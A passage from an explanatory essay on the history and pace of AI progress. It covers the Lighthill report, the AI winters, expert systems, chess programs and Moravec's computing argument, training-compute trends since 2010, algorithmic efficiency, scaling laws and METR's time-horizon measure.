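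These theorems do not apply to networks with further adjustable layers between input and output. For the two-input problem, one hidden unit can detect whether at least one input is on, and another whether both are. The output then switches on only when the first unit is active and the second is not. But researchers had no good way to train hidden layers. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, money for neural-net research "soon dwindled to almost nothing". The book was only one cause. Newell and Simon were also winning the argument that minds and computers are both symbol-processing machines, and Rosenblatt was dead by the mid-1970s.

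### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an outside opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey, dated July 1972, appears with comments by others in the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). Lighthill presented it as a layman's independent view for a council facing more and more grant applications. Haigh writes that it was specifically intended to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

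Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, or machines that replace people for a definite purpose. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between them, and consisted mainly of building robots that mimic human functions without doing a useful job. He found "rather respectable progress" in A and C, though with many disappointed hopes, and even less progress in B. He argued that because only B connected automation with brain research, the case for AI as a single field depended on it.

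McCarthy replied that Lighthill's scheme had no place for AI's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving for its own sake, whether people, animals or machines do it. This is a fair objection to the categories, but it does little to rebut Lighthill's complaint about results. McCarthy himself complained that too many researchers programmed a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining what made it work.

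The British government ended support for AI at all but two universities. The editors' overview in the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics that lasted almost a decade. The cause was different in the United States, where Congress, worried about military influence on universities, in 1973 barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work without a direct military use. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money had gone to MIT and Stanford with few conditions.

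### Did AI have a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argues that the first AI winter, which many histories date from 1974 to 1980, never happened. SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Its membership grew 23% a year through the supposed depth of the winter, slightly faster than before. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% in the nine years from 1969. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, a period most accounts describe as a golden age.

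Haigh's explanation is that the cuts fell on a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, went further and called the decade from 1975 AI's "boomtimes".

Membership figures measure interest, and a growing community can still be stuck. Danny Hillis, a student who visited the MIT laboratory in 1974, found it in "explosive growth". When he joined a few years later, the simple demonstrations had turned out to be no more than simple demonstrations, and the methods did not seem to work on larger problems. So AI seems to have grown as a profession in the 1970s while making little progress toward its founders' original ambition.

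### The expert systems boom and its collapse

By the 1980s most AI researchers had given up looking for one powerful method of reasoning and were trying to give programs knowledge. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the expert, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to a faulty rule and asked the expert how to correct it. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose group built the Mycin system for diagnosing blood infections, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a high-functioning professional.

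The showpiece was XCON, also known as R1, which turned customers' requirements for a Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computer into a complete list of compatible parts. It began with 480 rules. DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and MIT researchers founded two companies to sell Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run programs in Lisp.

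Then governments joined in. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned very successfully to present it as a threat to the American computer industry. The United States responded with an industrial research consortium and a military programme called Strategic Computing, and Britain and the European Community started programmes too.

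In 1984, with the boom at full strength, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case to the annual meeting of American AI researchers, in which Strategic Computing would fail, the Japanese would give up, every start-up would go under and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He said that some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening much as McDermott had described.

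Most companies could not keep expert systems working. The programs were supposed to replace scarce experts, but maintaining their rules required other scarce experts, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical employees doing this. Lisp machines lost out to cheaper general-purpose workstations. The US military gave up its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987, and the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without a commercial success. Haigh compares this with relational databases, which also went from disputed idea to university prototype to start-up companies at about the same time, but became a permanent part of business computing. Hype and government money therefore can't fully explain the bust, and expert systems also cost too much to run for what they did.

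Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point around 1999. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. AI researchers won the Turing Award in 1975 and 1994, but not in the years between or from 1995 to 2010.

### What computers could do by the 1990s

All of those figures track money, attention or prestige, not what the programs could do. The longest record of what they could do comes from chess. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) shows the rating of the best chess programs rising from 800 in 1956, the level of a hopeless beginner, to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

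Chess ratings translate into results by a formula. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means scoring about ten points for every one that the opponent scores. The programs gained 1,900 points in 41 years, or 46 points a year. On the rating scale that is a roughly straight climb right through both winters. In terms of expected results against a fixed opponent, it is an exponential with a tenfold gain every nine years or so. The earliest ratings are rough guesses, but no plausible correction would make the record flat.

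Moravec credits the programs' climb to a few good ideas, better knowledge of openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. Ten million is about 23 doublings, or one every 21 months, and the programs gained an average of 82 points per doubling.

The ideas mattered as much as the speed. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead fourteen half-moves on average. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a complete search to that depth would cover 35¹⁴, or about 4 × 10²¹, positions and take over 600,000 years. Alpha-beta pruning, which McCarthy had thought of at Dartmouth, can at best cut this to about 2 × 35⁷, or 130 billion, positions, which Deep Blue could examine in eleven minutes. Further shortcuts made the search fast enough for tournament play. At Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions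 per position, an ordinary computer running a million instructions a second would have needed 65 years for the same pruned search.

Checkers followed the same pattern. Arthur Samuel's program beat a state champion in its early years, and the University of Alberta's program Chinook won the world title in 1994, when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six draws. In 2007 Chinook's developers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. By then their database covered every position with ten or fewer pieces, almost 40 trillion in all. Because of combinatorial explosion, that is about 90 times the 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces.

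Board games are a narrow test, and programmers won at them by relying on memory and speed instead of anything like human judgement. Lighthill's survey allows a wider comparison because he listed what machines could and could not do in 1972. He thought printed character recognition was going well, handwriting was "incomparably more difficult", and progress in speech recognition and translation had been "very disappointing".

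- Handwriting. Bell Labs built a system that read handwritten digits, and from 1996 the company NCR used it in commercial machines for reading cheques.
- Speech. In 1984 an IBM system could transcribe a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. By 1992 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II handled any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words, on a workstation with extra signal-processing circuits. By the end of the decade people could buy usable dictation software for a home computer.
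- Translation. In the late 1980s IBM researchers got what Haigh calls spectacular results from a purely statistical method, which later became the basis of Google's and Microsoft's services.

Most of this happened during the real AI winter, some of it in the years when conference attendance was lowest. Much of it was not called AI. IBM did not consider its speech group's work to be AI, and companies in the 1990s sold rule-based programs as "business logic".

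Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covers a broader set of problems, including chess and Go, factoring large numbers, logical satisfiability and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that add up to a fairly smooth curve.

None of this amounts to general intelligence. Around the time of Deep Blue's victory, Minsky complained in an interview, which Hayes quotes, that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". He was right, and this is the best argument that progress was slow, although these specialized systems did keep improving.

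### Methods that paid off later

The cheque readers and dictation programs came from methods that AI's leaders had mostly ignored. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM stopped writing grammar rules for its speech recogniser and instead had it learn from text which words tend to follow which. The recogniser could then choose the most likely sentence among several that sounded alike. The group trained it on 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case.

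The same approach works for translation. Given a large set of French sentences paired with their English versions, a program can count which English words appear unusually often opposite *chat* and find "cat". It can then use the frequency of short English phrases to put the chosen words in order. The counts are its only source of information about grammar and meaning. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research.

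Neural nets came back through an answer to the problem of hidden layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on backpropagation. The network first processes an example and produces an output, and the difference from the right answer gives an error, E. The procedure then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight w would change E. Every weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

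w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η is a small step size. Repeated over many examples, this trains all the layers at once.

At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and his colleagues combined backpropagation with a convolutional network. This kind of network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, because a stroke of the pen looks the same wherever it falls. A 5 × 5 pixel detector has 25 weights and fits at 144 positions in a 16 × 16 image. Using a separate detector at each position would require 3,600 weights, and each detector would have to learn the same thing from scratch.

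These methods needed far more data and computing power than most researchers had, and neural nets stayed marginal outside a few uses until the 2010s. A standard 1983 AI textbook dismissed them in two sentences. Some of the ideas behind the recent rise were available for 25 years before they had much effect, so a chart of results from those years could not have shown their value.

### Moravec's million instructions per second

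Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had a simpler explanation for the disappointments. He argued that AI researchers' computers had stopped getting faster. In his 1998 essay, he wrote that general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). In his view, the field "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years.

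The cause was money. Computing got cheaper, but the sum that researchers could spend on each machine fell equally fast. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, gives these prices, to which the essay adds some of the models:

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Supercomputer | $10 million |
| 1970s | Large shared computer such as DEC's PDP-10 | $1 million |
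| Early 1980s | Minicomputer such as DEC's VAX | $100,000 |
| Late 1980s | Workstation such as the Sun-3 | $10,000 |
| 1990s | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars |

After 1990 the price of AI researchers' computers had little further to fall, so better hardware finally made the machines faster. They reached 10 MIPS in 1993, over 100 in 1997 and, according to Moravec's later chart *AI's Sudden Boil*, 1,000 in 2000.

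His figures are mostly consistent. He says computer power doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s. That is about a 1,000-fold increase from 1960 to 1980 and a 100-fold increase from 1980 to 1990, which together give the 100,000-fold increase he claims. He is less consistent about the 1960s. In the essay, the laboratories had already moved to cheaper machines, costing a few million dollars and with "a good fraction of a MIPS", but in the table they still have supercomputers. His flat line is therefore accurate only to within a factor of several, but that error is small compared with a factor of 100,000.

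Moravec showed how little 1 MIPS was by comparing it with the human retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. A typical AI computer of 1980 had a thousandth of that. That was enough to follow a white line on a mottled background, but following a road takes about 100 MIPS.

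This account also fits Haigh's membership figures. The number of researchers and machines grew quickly, which spread the money more thinly, so AI could flourish as a profession while no single program got more computing power.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available to anybody. If it was the typical one, funders could speed up AI by sacking most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied in the same exchange that researchers almost never had access to powerful machines, and that the special ones disappointed. In 1992 he had tried his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. He estimated that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to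 the other 1% would have put that 1% only about seven years ahead, and added that ten researchers could not do as much trial and error as a thousand.

Hanson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Moravec's examples (chess, vision, speech and handwriting) came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they thought these needed too much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that they believed were held back by a lack of knowledge, and faster machines might have done little for those. When pressed, Moravec allowed that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases but held that computing power was setting the pace. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that his old adviser, McCarthy, took the opposite view, writing that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. The Dartmouth organisers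 had similarly blamed their own programs in 1955.

The best evidence for Moravec comes from the projects that had unusually powerful computers. Computer makers lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily for forty years. Jelinek's speech group, which Moravec does not mention, had IBM's mainframes and was years ahead of the desktop products. But both groups also had methods that improved with more computing, whereas a faster computer would not have given XCON's engineers any more rules. Computing power probably explains much of the slowness in vision and speech, but little of it in expert systems.

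If Moravec is right, the computing power behind a typical AI program stayed flat for thirty years and then doubled every year. That is a real hockey stick, because the bend would be visible even on a logarithmic axis. But the bend comes around 1990, two decades before the usual date for the AI revolution.

### Dividing the seventy years by ideas

Franco and colleagues divide the seventy years by how researchers at different times answered the question "What kind of thing is intelligence, if a machine could have it?" They do not treat the period as a long preamble followed by a revolution. They also argue that as systems learn more, people do not contribute less but contribute elsewhere, mostly in places that "our instruments do not record".

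Chess ratings and MIPS figures don't measure the human work that went into AI in its early decades. Newell and Simon devised the Logic Theorist's rules of thumb themselves. The builders of expert systems spent their time interviewing specialists. Thousands of Carnegie Mellon volunteers recorded hundreds of hours of speech for Sphinx II in exchange for pizza and ice cream.

Between 1956 and 2010, researchers changed their minds at least twice about what a machine needs, moving from search to stored knowledge in the 1970s and from stored knowledge to statistics learned from data around 1990. These changes make it hard to treat the period as one long wait, but they don't measure how fast ability rose, so they don't settle whether progress was slow.

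## Why did the growth of computing bend upward around 2010?

Training compute gives a more consistent picture of AI's early decades than chess ratings, conference attendance or memoirs, because researchers can estimate it in the same unit for a learning machine of the 1950s and a language model of 2025. On a logarithmic axis, the curve of training compute bends upward around 2010.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled the longest version of it for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, from 123 milestone systems that appeared between 1952 and 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months. Afterwards it doubled every 5.7 months. The yearly growth factors are:

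2^(12/21.3) ≈ 1.5  (before 2010)

2^(12/5.7) ≈ 4.3  (after 2010)

Training compute grew about 40 million-fold between 2010 and 2022 at the new rate, whereas it would have grown about 110-fold at the old rate. The World Economic Forum's doubling times of 20 months and six months match the rounded figures in the paper's summary.

### How reliable is the bend?

Papers often leave out how much arithmetic a training run took, so researchers estimate it in one of two ways. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez worked through both in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), using the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Anyone who knows the design of a network can count its operations:

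1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Each multiply-add is two operations. The factor of 3 allows for backpropagation, which takes about twice as much work as producing the output in the first place. Anyone who knows only the hardware can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, and assume that the program used a third of their top speed:

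2 chips × 1.58 trillion operations a second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two methods often agree this well, and Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be right within a factor of two. The estimates count only each model's final training run and leave out trial runs and failures.

They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute, C, in each period:

log₁₀ C = a + b·t

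where t is the publication date in years and b is the slope in orders of magnitude a year. The doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301/b, so a slope of 0.17 gives about 21 months and a slope of 0.63 gives 5.7. To see how much the result depended on particular systems, they repeated the fit 1,000 times on random resamples, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. For the early period, 95% of the doubling times fell between 17 and 29 months. For the later one they fell between 4.3 and 9 months. The ranges are so far apart that errors in the estimates cannot explain the bend.

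The choice of systems is a bigger worry. Only 19 of them date from the 58 years before 2010, or about one every three years. To qualify, a system needed more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on earlier results, or use in a notable product. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so the researchers used their own judgement for these. They also dropped a few systems that used far less compute than others of their time.

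The date of the break is uncertain too, since the data show no jump. Moving the start of the later period from 2010 to 2012 hardly changes the doubling time on either side. A third trend, made up of 16 very large systems beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, is more doubtful. Their compute doubled every 9.9 months, but Sevilla and colleagues picked them out by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. The bend does not depend on this division, because compute doubled every 5.6 months across all 98 systems since 2010, including the large ones.

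The early line is harder to reconcile with Moravec's claim that AI researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. OpenAI added older systems to its analysis in 2019 and also found steady growth, with computing doubling about every two years from 1959 to 2012 and little sign of the AI winters. Both accounts could be right, because Moravec described the typical machine, while milestone systems may have come from groups that had better computers or ran them for longer. A pause of several years would also be hard to see with so few systems.

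### Why the estimates since 2012 disagreed

Amodei and Hernandez had found much faster growth than Sevilla and colleagues did. Their data covered about 15 systems, and training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, doubling every 3.4 months. But three years later, in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov calculated that the compute of the largest training run had doubled less than once since 2018, after about ten doublings in the three years before. Keeping up with Amodei and Hernandez's trend would have taken a run about 100 times the size of the one for GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

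Both analyses drew one line through a handful of very large systems. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than almost anything else of its time, so a trend line is too steep if it ends there and too flat if it starts there. Sevilla and colleagues tested this by limiting their data to the period OpenAI had covered. They got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure, and extending the data to 2022 brought it back to 5.7 months.

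It is uncertain how much compute AlphaGo Zero used. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's current list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, which is over 200 times less. The lower figure may leave out the games the program played to generate training data, which took most of its compute. By that figure, compute rose only 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, or one doubling every 5.8 months. How AlphaGo Zero's compute is counted can therefore explain the whole gap between the 3.4-month doubling time and the later estimates.

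Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) used three times as many estimates as the 2022 paper and replaced the hand-picked large systems with the models that ranked in the top ten for compute when they came out. Compute in this group grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. Compute for language models grew faster, by 9.5-fold a year from 2017, because they started small. Growth for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around 2020, when they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds.

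They have kept roughly to that rate. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is a billion times as much as AlexNet, which means training compute doubled 30 times in less than 13 years, or once every 5.1 months.

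| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, without the largest | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest only | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 12× |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2021 | Over 2 years | Under 1.4× |
| Epoch AI, top ten by compute | 2010–2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3× |
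| Epoch AI, frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Estimates based on more than a few systems mostly agree that computing has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2010. The growth rate changed once by a large amount and has changed much less since.

### Graphics chips, ImageNet and AlexNet

AlexNet used old methods. It was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, like the one Bell Labs had used to read cheques, and one of its three designers, Geoffrey Hinton, had co-written the 1986 paper on backpropagation. Researchers had previously lacked large labelled datasets and the computing power to train large networks on them.

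One reason was cheap parallel computing. Companies developed chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two gaming cards. At one operation per instruction, the same training would have taken 15,000 years on one of Moravec's 1 MIPS machines and 15 years on a 1,000 MIPS personal computer from 2000.

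The other was data, because a large network trained on too few examples memorises them instead of learning anything general. ImageNet, a collection of hand-labelled photographs, supplied 1.2 million training images. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet failed to include the right label in its top five guesses for about 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the next-best entry.

The change began before AlexNet. Researchers were training convolutional networks on GPUs by 2006, and in 2010 and 2011 a Swiss group used deep networks to beat earlier results on handwritten digits. Leading speech-recognition laboratories also turned to deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, between 2009 and early 2012. For these reasons, Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as the starting date. AlexNet's wide margin of victory later persuaded the rest of the field to adopt deep learning.

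AlexNet also gave people a reason to spend more on computing. Memory and training time had limited its size, which suggested that a bigger budget would produce a better network. According to OpenAI, most notable results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Using more than that brought little benefit at first. From 2016, specialised chips, faster connections between them and methods such as processing very large batches of examples together let researchers use many more chips at once.

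Epoch AI suggests that experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with the computing available, so researchers could scale up quickly just by using more of it. Experiments beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which may be why growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI is not confident of this explanation, but it fits the timing.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

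Compute can grow because a developer uses more chips, runs them for longer or buys faster ones. Epoch AI measured each of these for the largest training runs since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated from its logarithm. Together, the factors give 3.6-fold growth a year, a little below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on some factors.

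A faster chip may also cost more, so performance per dollar shows the effect of better technology more clearly. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the total processing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The result has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but it barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

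If compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending has to grow by

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times a year

The calculation mixes two periods, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price trend in 2023, but the result is close to the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. On a logarithmic scale, better value from chips accounts for only a quarter of the growth in compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had found slower growth, with the cost of training the most compute-intensive models rising 2.4-fold a year from 2016.

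The 1.49 is also almost exactly the rate at which training compute grew before 2010. The match is partly luck, but both figures are close to Moore's law, which suggests a simple explanation for the bend. Until about 2010, researchers' budgets for a training run changed little, so compute grew about as fast as hardware improved. Since then, hardware has kept improving at about the same pace, but budgets have risen sharply. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards, and five years later AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing of all kinds, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

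For computing, the answer to Franco and colleagues' question is mostly a change in budget. But the budget grew because researchers had switched to methods that, unlike expert systems, improved with more computing. The compute record doesn't show whether spending can keep growing like this.

### How much do better algorithms add?

Training compute doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. Researchers consider an algorithm twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same performance with half the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency, so a developer that uses five times as much compute with algorithms that are three times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute.

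The simplest way to estimate the gain is to fix a level of performance and measure how much compute later systems need to reach it. Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a statistical approach. They started from a formula that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022:

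L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of adjustable weights (parameters), and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants, including E, the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each weight and each word of text more effective by a constant percentage each year, and estimated the percentages that best fitted 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

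*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores from many tests instead of loss, and models them as

score = k · ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was 0.168. A year's better methods were therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Estimates have since risen further. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He acknowledges that the 2024 study assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which a critic had calculated could make the growth rate up to nine times too high. Compute and methods also improved together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

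Ho doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gain. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. He suspects that much of the improvement came from better training data, including text generated by other models. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits this explanation.

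Some of the measured gain may also come from scale itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute, and the savings overlapped. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the innovations together gave only 7.9-fold.

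The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the scale of 2023, the switch and one later correction to how developers balanced model size against data accounted for 88% of the efficiency gain they could explain, measured logarithmically. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest experiments used about 100,000 times less compute than the models they drew conclusions about.

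If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a good part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress is the delayed benefit of one invention, which developers gained by buying more computing. Improvement in methods would then depend on growth in hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that the past rate of improvement in methods can be measured separately from hardware growth, and multiplies the two rates to get a "conservatively" estimated tenfold rise in effective compute a year.

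*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives computing an even larger role, attributing progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold rise in compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from methods that all developers share. Individual developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same result.

All these estimates show efficiency gains, but nobody yet knows whether the gains add a little to the growth of compute or more than double it. Grace's 2013 report showed that efficiency was already improving before 2010. The language-model estimates start in 2012, too late to show whether efficiency began improving faster when the growth of compute sped up.

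### Scaling laws

The DeepMind formula is an example of a scaling law, a rule found by experiment that relates a model's error to its size, data and compute. For language models of this kind, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · D

The 6 is the same 2 × 3 as in the AlexNet calculation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

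The DeepMind researchers concluded that N and D should grow at the same rate, so a developer with five times the compute should multiply each by √5, or about 2.2. OpenAI's earlier rule had put more of the increase into N. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting the balance cut the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of two to four. Developers seem to have roughly followed the newer rule, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5-fold a year.

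With N and D in balance, the error falls as a power of compute. The power is small. Suppose that error is proportional to C^(−0.05). Then ten times the compute multiplies the error by

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

which is a cut of 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million times the compute. At the growth rate before 2010, that would take about 35 years. At fivefold a year it takes less than nine.

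In this example, a steep rise in computing therefore reduces error by only about 8% a year. Even that rate depends on exponential growth in compute. If compute rose by a fixed amount each year, every further 11% cut in error would take ten times as long as the one before. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) therefore argues that the field has to keep finding new gains in efficiency, much as chip makers did under Moore's law, but without an agreed timetable.

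A small fall in a model's average prediction error can still matter a great deal. Much of any text is easy to predict, so once a model has learned the common patterns, its remaining gains must come from harder passages, such as the next step of a proof. Because the average includes both easy and hard words, it can fall slowly even as the model gains new abilities.

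## Do measures of what AI can do also bend upward?

The record of training compute covers 1952 to the present in a single unit, but there is no such record for ability, because a test can distinguish between programs only if some pass and others fail. The Logic Theorist, for example, would score zero on every test that researchers now give to language models. Chess ratings are the longest record of ability, at about forty years, and they rise in a roughly straight line, but they cover only one game.

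The best-known measure of what general-purpose models can do, the time horizon, begins in 2019 with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has few scores from before 2022. Both start too late to show whether ability bent upward around 2010, when computing did, so they can only show whether it has bent since.

Extending the recent trend backwards doesn't fill the gap. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds. If horizons had doubled every seven months since 1956, the horizon in that year would have been 6 × 10⁻³³ seconds, which is meaningless for a computer program. Either ability grew much more slowly in the early decades, or the measure doesn't apply to early programs.

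### From timed engineers to a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, devised the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR applied this measure to 228 software tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier.

1. METR times people. Software engineers make about four attempts at each task, and an automatic scorer decides whether they succeeded. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers take 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the length is (20 × 40 × 80)^(1/3) = 40 minutes. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.
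2. The models attempt the same tasks several times each, without help, and the same scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. How long the model takes does not matter.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, then

   ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

   where α is the model's ability and β is how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer.
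4. The horizon is the length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the horizon is

   h = 2^(α/β)

Take a model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.7, with t in minutes. Its horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes.

| Task length | α − β · log₂ t | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.8 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | −1.4 | 20% |
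| 17 hours | −2.8 | 6% |

A later model with the same β and an α of 4.9 has a horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes, so adding 0.7 to α doubles the horizon. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates and only then plots them against those dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

### How fast the horizon has grown

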